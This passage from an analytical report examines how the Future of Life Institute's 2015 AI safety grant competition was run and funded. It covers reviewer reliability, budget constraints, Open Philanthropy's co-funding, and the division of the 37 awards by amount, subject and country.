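The advice about budgets probably had larger effects. After the first round, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win, because its AI reviewers had said so. FLI had announced project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, so it was in effect advising finalists to ask for less than the advertised minimum. Ten of the 32 successful research projects ended up below $100,000, three of them by less than $2,000, so applicants or reviewers apparently had that figure in mind when they settled the budgets.

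Small grants let the panel support more projects, but a $90,000 proposal could take as much work to write as a $400,000 one. With an even chance of success, the smaller proposal would bring in $45,000 on average. A leading university laboratory might reasonably spend that time applying for a larger grant elsewhere.

The same money could be decisive for a small organisation. Katja Grace, who ran a forecasting project called AI Impacts, received $49,310. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website.

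Between the rounds, some applicants from leading institutions withdrew proposals that Open Philanthropy considered strong. It suspected that the long proposals, modest funding and pressure on budgets had contributed. It based this on several applicants who had considered withdrawing for these reasons but stayed, and had no opportunity to ask those who withdrew. It also thought the withdrawals might help explain why deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

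The withdrawals partly fitted FLI's aim of complementing conventional funding, since a team with better options elsewhere is a poor candidate for such a grant. But FLI also wanted mainstream AI researchers to take up safety, and people at leading institutions were well placed to influence their colleagues. A larger minimum grant might have kept more of them from withdrawing, but it would have meant fewer awards.

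Open Philanthropy thought a longer schedule and more advice from people experienced with AI grant calls would have prevented some of these problems. FLI changed some of its communications after Open Philanthropy passed on applicants' concerns. One unsuccessful team regretted that FLI had funded no work on containing AI systems, though it thought some of the winning projects were promising.

### How far expert reviewers agree

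FLI promised a review "similar to that employed by all major U.S. scientific funding agencies". Researchers have since studied how well such reviews work, especially at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement on the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they converted a given number of weaknesses into a score, as Pier explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. FLI's reviewers could easily have differed in the same way, since they were given eight factors to judge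 but no weights for them.

In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. FLI held only one panel meeting, so nobody knows how many of the 37 winners a second panel would have chosen.

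These results probably make peer review look worse than it is. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes that the NIH had eventually funded every application in the experiment, some after revision. Reviewers who can easily tell a good proposal from a hopeless one may still disagree about 25 good ones. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports that seven earlier studies had put the reliability of averaged scores between 0 and 0.5. It adds that several of them used a narrow range of applications, and that analyses of the full range gave about 0.6.

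Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, as opposed to who happened to read them. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists re-review 48 proposals for the main type of NIH grant. They estimated that three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2 and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Both figures correspond to an *r* of about 0.08. The NIH had eventually funded all of these proposals too, so reliability is probably higher in an ordinary competition.

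The best evidence on ordinary competitions is from Norway. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four funders. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for an application's average score. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Reviewers whom funders chose for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than the others, possibly because specialists notice more points on which informed people differ. Recruiting better experts would therefore not have guaranteed FLI more consistent results.

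Based on the Norwegian figures, three reviewers per proposal would have given FLI's review a reliability of about 0.40 to 0.55. If all 16 reviewers had read every full proposal, the reliability would have been about 0.78 to 0.87, and each reviewer would have had about 1,100 pages to read, a heavy but feasible load. The reliability calculation assumes that every extra reviewer is as informative as the first, which is doubtful when an economist scores a proposal on software verification.

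Reviewers also agree more about weak applications than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the best. Level of expertise made no difference. If FLI's reviewers were similar, the March screening was probably good at removing weak proposals, and chance had more influence on the choice among finalists. The March cut-off may have been uncertain too. Open Philanthropy believed that ten proposals had survived the screening only because Amodei supported them, and four of those won grants.

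Research on whether scores predict later results supports the same conclusion. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which better scores were associated with more citations and patents. A reanalysis found this relationship in the top 2% of scores, but almost none between 2% and 20%. FLI funded about 12% of its applicants, so many of its decisions fell in the range where scores may predict little. However, medical research is very different from AI safety, and citations are an imperfect measure of a project's worth in either field.

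An investigator's track record is a less reliable guide in a new field. In the experiment by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because publications and previous grants are easy to count. In 2015 such a count would mostly have measured success in other subjects, so it would have favoured established professors over people who had thought longer about advanced AI. FLI's panel did not rely on such counts alone, since several winners worked outside universities.

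Reviewers can agree much more closely under other arrangements. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports high agreement among the reviewers of a large European fellowship programme, which usually assigned three experts to each proposal. That programme had years to refine its procedure, whereas FLI was running its first competition. Reviewers who agree can also be wrong, since those with similar training may share blind spots. Because researchers did not yet know which approaches would work, some disagreement among reviewers was probably healthy.

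### The cost of competing

A competition also uses up the time of everyone who enters it. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, built a mathematical model of this cost. A researcher with an idea of scientific value *v* decides how strong a proposal to write, *x*, so as to maximise

(*v*₀ + *v*) · *η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*) · *c*(*v*, *x*).

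Here *η*(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins, and *c*(*v*, *x*) is the value of the research the applicant gives up to write it. Some of the writing improves the research itself, and *k* is the share of that value the applicant recovers this way. The term *v*₀ stands for private rewards such as prestige or promotion.

When a funder supports a smaller share of applicants, researchers must work harder to keep the same chance of winning or accept a lower one. If reviewers are perfect and many applicants compete for a single award, the wasted effort equals the value of the winning research, so science gains nothing. Imperfect reviewers reduce the waste because polishing a proposal makes less difference. Private rewards increase the waste because applicants put in more effort without changing who wins.

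FLI's two stages should have limited the work of applying. Full proposals of 15 pages from all 300 applicants would have come to 4,500 pages, and inviting only a quarter of them reduced this to about 1,100. But when two divisions of the NSF introduced a two-stage process in 2012, partly to reduce the work for applicants, the total workload hardly fell, and they later abandoned it. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications in 2014, and researchers spent more time on them. Gross and Bergstrom argue that effort depends on the value of the prize and the number of awards, not on the format. If so, FLI's advice to ask for less money would have reduced the effort people were willing to make, and the withdrawals are consistent with that.

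The model is only a rough guide to FLI's competition. Gross and Bergstrom did not fit its parameters to data, and it describes established competitions in which applicants have learned the odds, which nobody could have known in 2015. The value of writing a proposal, *k*, was also probably higher than usual. Open Philanthropy thought one benefit of the call was that it prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they might do about safety, and rejected applicants could have benefited in this way too.

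Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery to reduce the waste. Reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and the winners are drawn at random from those. The efficiency of the competition then depends on how many proposals qualify for the draw, not on how many win. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* links a draw in one German programme to lower estimated costs and more women among those funded. FQxI now awards some small grants to its members by lottery, according to its *fulcrum grants* page.

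FLI could have picked the winners by lottery from its 75 or so finalists, but it would have done so without comparing budgets or judging each proposal closely. It needed close review to detect "fishing for money", its term for recasting an existing research programme to suit the call, which it had ruled out. A reviewer can easily miss this in a 500-word summary. A lottery is more attractive when every qualifying proposal is clearly worth funding, and Open Philanthropy's reading of the first round suggests that FLI could not count on that.

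### Letting the funder choose

A funder can also seek out promising researchers and fund them on its own judgement. Gross and Bergstrom mention such scouting as another way to reduce the time researchers spend on proposals. It is particularly useful in a new field when the important questions are hard to specify in a call for proposals, because the funder can explain in conversation what it wants and find out whether the researcher shares its aims. A public offer of money encourages researchers to describe their current work in new terms. A year and a half into the FLI projects, Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about researchers who nominally addressed safety but continued work they would have done anyway.

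A funder that scouts for grantees risks finding mostly people it already knows and likes. Gross and Bergstrom warn that scouting can give more to those who have already succeeded and create new barriers for under-represented groups. In a small field, few outsiders may also know enough to tell the funder it is wrong. Peer review brings in people with no stake in the funder's theory, and an open call reaches applicants the funder has never heard of.

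The choice of method would have affected which projects won. In its later review, Open Philanthropy said it would probably not have been interested in directly funding the six policy and strategy projects among the 37, though it had not examined them in depth. FLI's founders, most of whom came from outside AI, had less basis for choosing on their own. The 2015 round combined the two methods, because Open Philanthropy read the applications itself and argued for some that the other reviewers might have turned down.

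## Limits on the money and the second funder

The review panel ranked the proposals, but the terms of Musk's gift also affected which ones FLI could fund. Open Philanthropy's contribution added to the total and made it easier to work within those terms.

### From the gift to the researcher

The winners' money came from FLI's donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, not directly from FLI. The US Internal Revenue Service describes such a fund as an account that a charity runs, made up of contributions from an individual donor. Once the donor has contributed, the charity legally controls the money, and the donor may only advise on its use.

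The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained in its call that the fund would pay each winner's institution, which would pass the money to the lead researcher. Researchers would report to FLI, while the fund dealt mostly with the institutions' grants offices. This suited an organisation run by volunteers, but FLI could not legally promise anyone a grant. The fund apparently followed FLI's advice, since FLI still counted 37 grant recipients in 2017.

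Independent researchers needed an institution by the second round, and the Future of Life Institute offered to suggest organisations that could administer a grant for them. Its list of awards lists both Kaj Sotala and Long Ouyang under Theiss Research, which suggests that they used such an arrangement. Institutions outside the United States had to prove that they were equivalent to a non-profit, for example by supplying their charter and a list of key staff and board members.

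### The cap on overhead

FLI capped institutions' overhead at 15%. If a university charges overhead as a percentage of a project's direct costs, a $250,000 grant at that rate pays for about $217,000 of research. If the same university charged 50% on federal grants, it would need about $326,000 from a federal agency to do the same work.

FLI used this argument to persuade finalists to ask for less. In an email that Open Philanthropy quotes, it told them that $250,000 from FLI should go as far as a significantly larger federal grant, and urged them to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". The cap did not make research cheaper, because universities still had to pay for heating and payroll and find the rest of the money elsewhere.

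FLI's cap was probably normal for private philanthropy. A sample list from NIH (2025) gives maximum overhead rates of 10% for the Gates Foundation's grants to universities, 12% for the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and 15% for the Templeton Foundation. The list was published ten years after FLI's call, and NIH had a reason to pick funders with low rates because it was arguing for lower overhead on its own grants.

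The email also suggested that a team might do better to accept a small grant and apply for a follow-up, which FLI hoped to offer "in the near future". FLI did not open its next competition until December 2017, according to its *2017 Annual Report* (2018), and that one focused on AI at or above the human level. A team that cut its budget in 2015 hoping for a second grant therefore had a long wait, and its project might no longer have been suitable.

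### Three-year projects on one-year grants

Most of the funded projects were due to last more than a year, but each team received its money as a series of one-year grants. MIRI, for example, announced in *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) that it had won $250,000 over three years for workshops and a few person-years of research. That is about $83,000 a year, and each renewal depended on a satisfactory progress report.

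FLI presented the annual renewals as a way to move money towards the projects that were going best. Open Philanthropy attributed the one-year grants to the structure of the funding available to FLI. Both may be correct. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that a single grant for the whole period would have made it easier to plan their work, hire people and get their universities' approval. A professor offering a three-year post, for instance, needs a guarantee of funding for the second and third years. Open Philanthropy considered this a minor lesson.

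The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid the grants over several years. It spent about $2.6 million on AI research projects in 2015, $2.2 million in 2016 and $1.2 million in 2017, based on the totals and percentages in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) and its report for 2017. FLI described the 2017 payments as mostly second instalments of three-year projects, so it probably still had third instalments to pay.

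### Two million dollars a year

FLI also had to spend Musk's $6 million evenly over three years, funding $2 million of research each year. Open Philanthropy explained that this made it essentially impossible to use the whole budget if FLI funded any project lasting only one or two years.

The difficulty arises because the projects were all due to start at about the same time and generally needed the same amount each year. Suppose project *i* costs *cᵢ* a year and lasts *dᵢ* years. FLI's spending in year *t* is then

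*S*ₜ = the sum of *cᵢ* over all projects with *dᵢ* ≥ *t*.

Annual spending can only fall as projects end, so *S*₁ ≥ *S*₂ ≥ *S*₃. Since *S*₁ cannot exceed $2 million, the three years add up to $6 million only if each of them is $2 million, which requires every project to last three years.

For example, suppose the panel chooses a group of three-year projects costing $1.8 million a year and a one-year project costing $200,000, which together use up the first year's $2 million. When the short project ends, FLI has $200,000 left over in each of the next two years, so $400,000 of the gift goes unspent. Yet the panel had to reject other good proposals because all of the first year's money was committed.

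There are two ways to avoid this. The team with the short project can spread its $200,000 over three years, at about $67,000 a year, which frees about $133,000 a year for another three-year project. Or a second funder can pay for the short project, and Musk's money can then support another three-year project costing $200,000 a year.

| Treatment of the $200,000 project | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
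|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's money pays for it in one year | $2.0m | $1.8m | $1.8m | $5.6m |
| The team spreads it over three years | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m | $6.0m |
| A second funder pays for it | $2.2m | $2.0m | $2.0m | $6.2m |

In the last case, $200,000 of new money without the restriction increases the total by $600,000, because it also releases $400,000 that FLI could not otherwise have spent.

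Grace's forecasting project, AI Impacts, is an example of a short award. FLI recommended $49,310 for one year of work from September 2015. If the money had come from Musk's budget, $49,310 would have gone unused in each of the next two years, or $98,620 in all. FLI could have offered that money to existing grantees when it renewed their awards, but this would not have helped applicants it had already turned down.

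Open Philanthropy used both solutions. Its money could pay for shorter projects, and it asked some teams that had applied for one or two years of funding whether they could receive the money over a longer period. Many agreed. Howie Lempel, who ran its work on global catastrophic risks, helped design the final budgets. Open Philanthropy thought about ten projects would probably have lost some value without his help.

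Spreading a budget over several years can slow a project, since a team that could have finished in one year may have to work part-time or wait for its second payment. It might also partly explain why Open Philanthropy later found the annual budgets of many three-year projects so low. A $100,000 project spread over three years has only about $33,000 a year, although its total funding is the same.

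### Why Open Philanthropy contributed

Open Philanthropy had named risks from AI as a priority in March 2015. It followed the competition from the start, intending to contribute if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Lempel read the first-round applications with Amodei and concluded that $6 million would not be enough.

Open Philanthropy raised the possibility of a grant near the end of the first round. Around May, it told FLI that it planned to recommend at least $1 million, partly so that FLI could plan the second round. Its representatives attended the panel meeting in late June and concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on how much it gave. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the panel had placed among the strongest. FLI announced the winners on 1 July, but Good Ventures, the foundation that created Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, dates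 the award to August.

Open Philanthropy also wanted influence over the process, and hoped that FLI would involve a potential funder more than an ordinary observer. Much of its influence came from the prospect of a grant, before it had paid anything. Because this was the first call of its kind, Open Philanthropy wanted academics to feel that applying had been worthwhile, and it worried that rejecting talented applicants might discourage them from working on safety.

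Open Philanthropy's grant provided additional funding only if it paid for work that would not have been done without it. Otherwise, it saved money for whoever would have paid instead, whether FLI, Musk, a university or a government agency.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI would have funded the extra projects by itself. The awards on FLI's list add up to $6.7 million, and FLI gave the total as $7.1 million, so Musk's first $6 million could not have covered them all at the same budgets. FLI had a claim on another $4 million from Musk, which it said in *$11M AI safety research program launched* would go to the areas that turned out to be most promising. Before making its grant, Open Philanthropy considered whether the first round might get a larger share of Musk's money if the proposals were unusually good, and decided this was unlikely.

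The second funder was less sure about other funders, but did not consider this a major concern because it also valued the success of the competition as a whole. This is a reasonable defence of the grant, but it is harder to test than a claim about particular projects. A second funder might make a competition more credible, but nobody can compare this one with the same competition run on Musk's money alone.

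### What the contribution changed

A year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy assessed what its involvement had achieved. About eight of the 37 funded projects had been "below the bar" when it decided to recommend its grant. It was not completely confident that it had made these projects possible, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by giving less to others. In that case, the grant would have partly paid for larger budgets. This assessment was more cautious than Open Philanthropy's 2015 statement.

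Open Philanthropy then read the first-year reports of the eight projects. Six appeared to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. This suggests that the panel had not resorted to funding weak proposals, but the evidence is weak. The grantees reported on their own work, knowing that FLI would use the reports to decide on renewals, and Open Philanthropy did not publish a similar count for the other 29 projects. It also avoided naming most projects to avoid damaging anyone's reputation, so outsiders cannot check its assessment of these eight.

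Amodei's part in the first-round screening is a second piece of evidence. He argued for eleven proposals, and ten advanced. Six of the ten won nothing. The panel rejected four of those six, and the other two either lost or withdrew, but Open Philanthropy's notes did not show which. It was also unclear whether the ten had needed his support to advance.

Open Philanthropy treated the awards to four of the ten proposals Amodei had backed as a sign that his presence had probably been beneficial. However, Amodei sat on the panel that chose them, so its decision was not an independent check on his judgement. About half of the other finalists won, a slightly higher rate, although with only ten proposals the difference could easily be chance. Proposals that needed an advocate to survive the screening were probably close to the cut-off, and their 40% success rate suggests that the cut-off had excluded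 other fundable work too.

The four projects and the eight may overlap, so Open Philanthropy should not be credited with 12. Amodei's influence was also separate from the money. FLI could have invited him to review proposals without Open Philanthropy's funding, though it might have had less reason to do so.

Open Philanthropy thought its grant probably added little to the competition's wider effects, such as making safety research more respectable, because the competition would have gone ahead without the money. Lempel believed the benefits of taking part justified the $1,186,000, but he was less confident that they justified the substantial amount of time he spent.

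### Fundraiser and partner

FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while the two organisations were trying to choose the best research together. This gave FLI a reason to present the proposals and the review favourably, although as a partner it also had reason to point out their weaknesses. Open Philanthropy could read all the paperwork, but it felt that FLI had not always drawn enough attention to certain problems.

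Open Philanthropy noticed that FLI had overestimated the number of very strong first-round proposals. FLI wanted a rough idea of how much money to expect before deciding how many applicants to invite to the second round, but Open Philanthropy needed to know how many good proposals there were before naming a figure. If it had relied on FLI's estimate instead of reading the proposals itself, it might have promised more money than the strongest proposals needed.

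The mistake was not necessarily deliberate, since Open Philanthropy was also impressed by the general standard of the proposals. In *Future of Life Institute general support*, it recalled "an unexpectedly high number of strong proposals". There could easily have been more strong proposals than Open Philanthropy first expected but fewer than FLI's poll implied.

Open Philanthropy blamed itself for what it called a relatively significant misunderstanding over the public announcement. It had not understood when FLI planned to issue the press release, and had failed to say that it expected more time to review the text. It resolved to agree on such expectations earlier in future. The release named both funders, and so did the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015), although its headline mentioned only Musk. Oxford credited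 both funders with the policy centre's grant of about £1 million, so the public statements do not show whose money paid for which project.

Despite these problems, Open Philanthropy recommended another $100,000 for FLI's general costs in 2016, citing its network, its values and its ability to get things done.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its ties to the people involved. Daniel Dewey helped FLI run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy, where he helped assess the results. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Five had worked for or been associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the people deciding on the grant had also worked. MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Such ties were hard to avoid in a small field, but they make Open Philanthropy's favourable opinion of the selection less independent.

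FLI's staff also reviewed both the 2015 account and the later assessment before Open Philanthropy published them, so they could correct errors and perhaps ask for gentler wording. The criticisms of FLI are therefore more convincing than the praise, because FLI could dispute both but had little reason to dispute the praise.

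## How the money was divided among the 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could award at most $7,186,000, with $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Its 2015 annual report lists the amount it recommended for each of the 37 winners. The 32 project grants total $4,756,023, the four grants for conferences and education total $448,807, and the only center grant is $1,500,000. Together they come to $6,704,830.

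| Lead researcher | Institution | Type of grant | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | Center | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Project | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi | University of Padova | Project | $275,000 |
| Percy Liang | Stanford University | Project | $255,160 |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford University | Project | $250,000 |
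| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | Project | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans | University of Oxford | Project | $227,212 |
| Vincent Conitzer | Duke University | Project | $200,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State University | Project | $200,000 |
| David Parkes | Harvard University | Project | $200,000 |
| Andre Platzer | Carnegie Mellon University | Project | $200,000 |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon University | Project | $200,000 |
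| Daniel Weld | University of Washington | Project | $200,000 |
| Michael Wellman | University of Michigan | Project | $200,000 |
| Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA | Project | $196,650 |
| Wendell Wallach | Yale University | Conference or education | $180,000 |
| Heather Roff | University of Denver | Project | $136,918 |
| Brian Ziebart | University of Illinois at Chicago | Project | $134,247 |
| Michael Wooldridge | University of Oxford | Project | $125,000 |
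| Fuxin Li | Georgia Institute of Technology | Project | $121,642 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | Project | $119,670 |
| Peter Asaro | The New School | Project | $116,974 |
| Anna Salamon | Center for Applied Rationality | Conference or education | $111,757 |
| Alex Aiken | Stanford University | Project | $100,813 |
| Seth Baum | Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Project | $100,000 |
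| Long Ouyang | Theiss Research | Project | $99,750 |
| Benjamin Rubinstein | University of Melbourne | Project | $98,532 |
| Seth Herd | University of Colorado | Project | $98,400 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford University | Conference or education | $88,050 |
| Michael Webb | Stanford University | Project | $76,318 |
| Moshe Vardi | Rice University | Conference or education | $69,000 |
| Paul Christiano | University of California, Berkeley | Project | $50,000 |
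| Adrian Weller | University of Cambridge | Project | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace | MIRI | Project | $49,310 |
| Ramana Kumar | University of Cambridge | Project | $36,750 |
| Bart Selman | Cornell University | Project | $24,950 |
| Kaj Sotala | Theiss Research | Project | $20,000 |

The amounts that Grace, MIRI and Oxford announced for their own awards match the list. But the list shows what FLI recommended before the work began. FLI renewed most grants a year at a time, so a team could eventually receive more or less than its listed amount.

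### Why the published totals differ

In July, Tegmark announced that FLI planned to award about $7 million, which is the list's total rounded to the nearest million. The annual report also gives $7.1 million, about $395,000 more than its own list, and FLI's current page about the programme gives $6.5 million, about $205,000 less. FLI did not explain either of the last two figures.

The $7.1 million may be the money available rather than the sum of the awards. The two funders' contributions total $7,186,000, which is $7.1 million when truncated, though it rounds to $7.2 million. If FLI spent all of Open Philanthropy's grant, the listed awards would have needed only $5,518,830 of Musk's first $6 million. The remaining $481,170 could be money FLI was unable to use because it had to spend $2 million a year. The cost of running the competition is a weaker explanation for the difference, since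 peer review took only about $58,000. FLI could also have increased some awards after July, but the annual report would then probably list the higher amounts.

The $6.5 million could be what FLI eventually paid, if it reduced or stopped some grants when they came up for renewal. It had spent about $6 million on the projects by the end of 2017 and probably still had some third-year instalments to pay. Alternatively, someone may have left some awards out of the total. Without the two grants for training students, the total is $6,505,023, but this match is probably a coincidence, because leaving out any one of 12 other awards would also give a total that rounds to $6.5 million. The programme page also counts 37 recipients and describes both training projects. Only a record of the payments to each team could settle the question.

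The percentages below are shares of the listed $6,704,830. The $11M in the title of the press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, is the sum of Open Philanthropy's grant and Musk's entire $10 million.

### Many small projects and one large centre

Project grants ranged from $20,000 for Sotala to $342,727 for Russell, which was about two-thirds of the advertised $500,000 maximum. The median was about $130,000 and the mean about $149,000. Over three years, a median grant would provide only about $43,000 a year.

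Ten of the 32 projects received less than the advertised minimum of $100,000. Together they received $604,010, or 13% of the money for projects, while the 13 projects with at least $200,000 received 63%. The money for the ten small grants would have paid for about three more grants of $200,000, so making them allowed FLI to support many more people without taking much from the larger projects.

The awards cluster around $100,000 and $200,000. Five projects received within $2,000 of $100,000, as FLI's advice to finalists would suggest. Seven received exactly $200,000, and no award was between $136,918 and $196,650. Seven teams in different subjects are unlikely to have calculated the same costs independently. The panel could adjust budgets under the terms of the call, so it may have offered several teams the same amount, or the teams may have received similar advice about what to request.

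Bostrom's centre received 22% of all the money, more than the 17 smallest projects combined. Its $1.5 million was the maximum for a center grant in the call, although the copy of the call on FLI's current programme page gives $2 million. The call described a center grant as money to organise, direct and fund research, possibly at several institutions. The centre was therefore more like a small research programme than a single project, and one would expect it to cost several times as much.

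### The awards by subject

FLI classified the awards only by type of grant. Farquhar (2017) observed in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that people's impression of what a field consists of helps shape what they invest in, so a classification by subject can affect later funding decisions. The categories and totals below are this report's own, based on the main aim in each project's summary.

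| Subject | Lead researchers | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, verification and explanation | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Platzer, Rubinstein, Veloso, Ziebart | 10 | $1,660,144 | 24.8% |
| Policy centre | Bostrom | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22.4% |
| Value learning and machine ethics | Christiano, Conitzer, Evans, Rossi, Russell, Sotala, Weld | 7 | $1,314,939 | 19.6% |
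| Control of self-improving or very advanced agents | Fallenstein, Herd, Kumar, Steunebrink, Weller | 5 | $631,800 | 9.4% |
| Economics and multi-agent systems | Parkes, Vardi, Webb, Wellman | 4 | $545,318 | 8.1% |
| Law and research ethics | Asaro, Wallach, Wooldridge | 3 | $421,974 | 6.3% |
| Forecasting and strategy | Baum, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman | 4 | $293,930 | 4.4% |
| Education | Salamon, Steinhardt | 2 | $199,807 | 3.0% |
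| Autonomous weapons | Roff | 1 | $136,918 | 2.0% |

Forecasting and strategy received four awards, as many as economics, but little more than half as much money. Its grants averaged about $73,000, compared with $166,000 for robustness and $188,000 for value learning and machine ethics. Counting awards alone would therefore overstate its share of the funding and greatly understate the policy centre's.

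Several projects fit more than one category. The largest doubtful case is machine ethics, which means giving AI systems moral rules or the ability to make moral judgements. Conitzer, Rossi and Weld received a combined $675,000 for such projects, which are counted here under value learning. They belong there if the category covers all attempts to give machines acceptable values, but not if it covers only learning what people want. Excluding them would leave four value learning awards totalling $639,939 and reduce the category's share of the total from 19.6% to 9.5%.

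The Future of Life Institute's announcement mentions three projects on learning human preferences from behaviour, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford. Open Philanthropy named Russell, Evans and Christiano as leaders of value-learning projects. Christiano's grant could also count as control, because it concerned how a human operator could oversee an AI system without approving every action. Moving it would raise the control category to $681,800, or 10.2% of the total. Kumar's project could instead count as verification, since it used formal proofs, and Weller's as ethics, since it looked at AI agents that police other agents. Control would then fall to $545,050, or 8.1%. These choices noticeably change the number of awards in each category but change the amount of money much less.

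Ouyang's project, a similar case, aimed to help software infer what a user means from a few examples. This resembles value learning but concerns ordinary programming tasks. Moving its $99,750 from robustness to value learning and machine ethics would change their shares to 23.3% and 21.1% respectively, and robustness would remain the largest category.

The funders' own categories are also uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) counts six policy and strategy projects but doesn't name them. Combining the centre with the forecasting and strategy projects in the table gives only five. The sixth might be one of several projects on law, weapons or the economy that also aimed to advise policymakers.

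### Expected and actual shares

In its call, the Future of Life Institute had expected to spend "very roughly" 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. The actual division would depend on the number and quality of the applications.

To compare the results with these expectations, one can count robustness, value learning, machine ethics and control as computer science; the centre, forecasting and strategy as policy; and economics, law, research ethics and weapons as the third area. The last three columns each change one part of this classification. Some columns do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

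| Area | Expected | Main count | With machine ethics under ethics | With Parkes and Wellman under computer science | With conferences under education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 54% | 44% | 60% | 54% |
| Policy | 20% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 16% | 27% | 11% | 13% |
| Education | 15% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 7% |

In the main count, computer science and the area of law, ethics and economics both came close to what FLI expected, but this depends on where machine ethics is counted. The call listed it under law and ethics. The three winning teams, however, mostly proposed to build algorithms, and they were working on how to put moral constraints into a system as well as which constraints to choose. Computer science therefore describes their work better, though counting them there departs from the call's headings.

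The grants to Parkes and Wellman could be reclassified in the opposite direction, out of law, ethics and economics. Parkes applied economic theory to groups of learning machines, and Wellman planned to simulate trading programs to find weaknesses in financial markets. Both projects used economics to study AI systems, so either label is reasonable. Moving both grants would take $400,000 out of law, ethics and economics, more than a third of that area's money.

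Policy exceeded its expected share largely because of one award, for the centre. The expected 20% of the $6 million that FLI originally planned to distribute would have been $1.2 million, less than the centre alone received. FLI therefore could not have funded a centre at the top of its advertised range and kept to the estimate. Without the centre, computer science would make up 69% of the remaining money and forecasting and strategy less than 6%. This one decision affected all the percentages, which is a good reason not to read them as a precise measure of the panel's priorities.

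Education fell furthest short of its expected share, which at 15% would have been about $1,006,000. The two education projects received about a fifth of that. Salamon was to run a workshop for 45 AI students and keep in touch with them afterwards, and Steinhardt was to run a summer programme for exceptionally gifted high-school students. Adding Wallach's workshops and Vardi's one-day summit on the future of work, which FLI placed in its combined category of conference and education grants, raises the total to $448,807, still less than half of the expected share.

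Education received less than expected partly because its projects were inexpensive. The two education grants averaged about $100,000, so FLI would have needed to award about ten to spend the expected amount. FLI did not publish the number of applications in each area, so it is impossible to tell whether few people applied, the panel thought their proposals weak, or research was deliberately favoured over training.

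### Countries and institutions

Most of the money went to the United States and Britain, although FLI had promised a worldwide competition. American institutions received 28 awards worth $4,076,016, or 61% of the total, and British ones received six worth $2,058,632, or 31%. Britain's share falls to 11% if the policy centre's award is excluded. The other three awards went to Padova in Italy ($275,000), the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA ($196,650) and Melbourne in Australia ($98,532).

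According to the annual report, the winning teams were in six countries on three continents. The institutions it lists are on three continents but in only five countries. The sixth country may be where a partner institution was located, or where an independent researcher lived whose grant was administered from elsewhere. No institution in Asia, Africa or Latin America appears on the list. FLI did not publish the applicants' countries, so this could reflect who applied as much as whom the panel chose.

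The University of Oxford received $1,852,212 through three awards, more than a quarter of all the money, although this included funding for a joint centre with Cambridge. Stanford received the most awards, five, but they totalled only $770,341. Carnegie Mellon received $400,000 and Berkeley $392,727, each through two awards.

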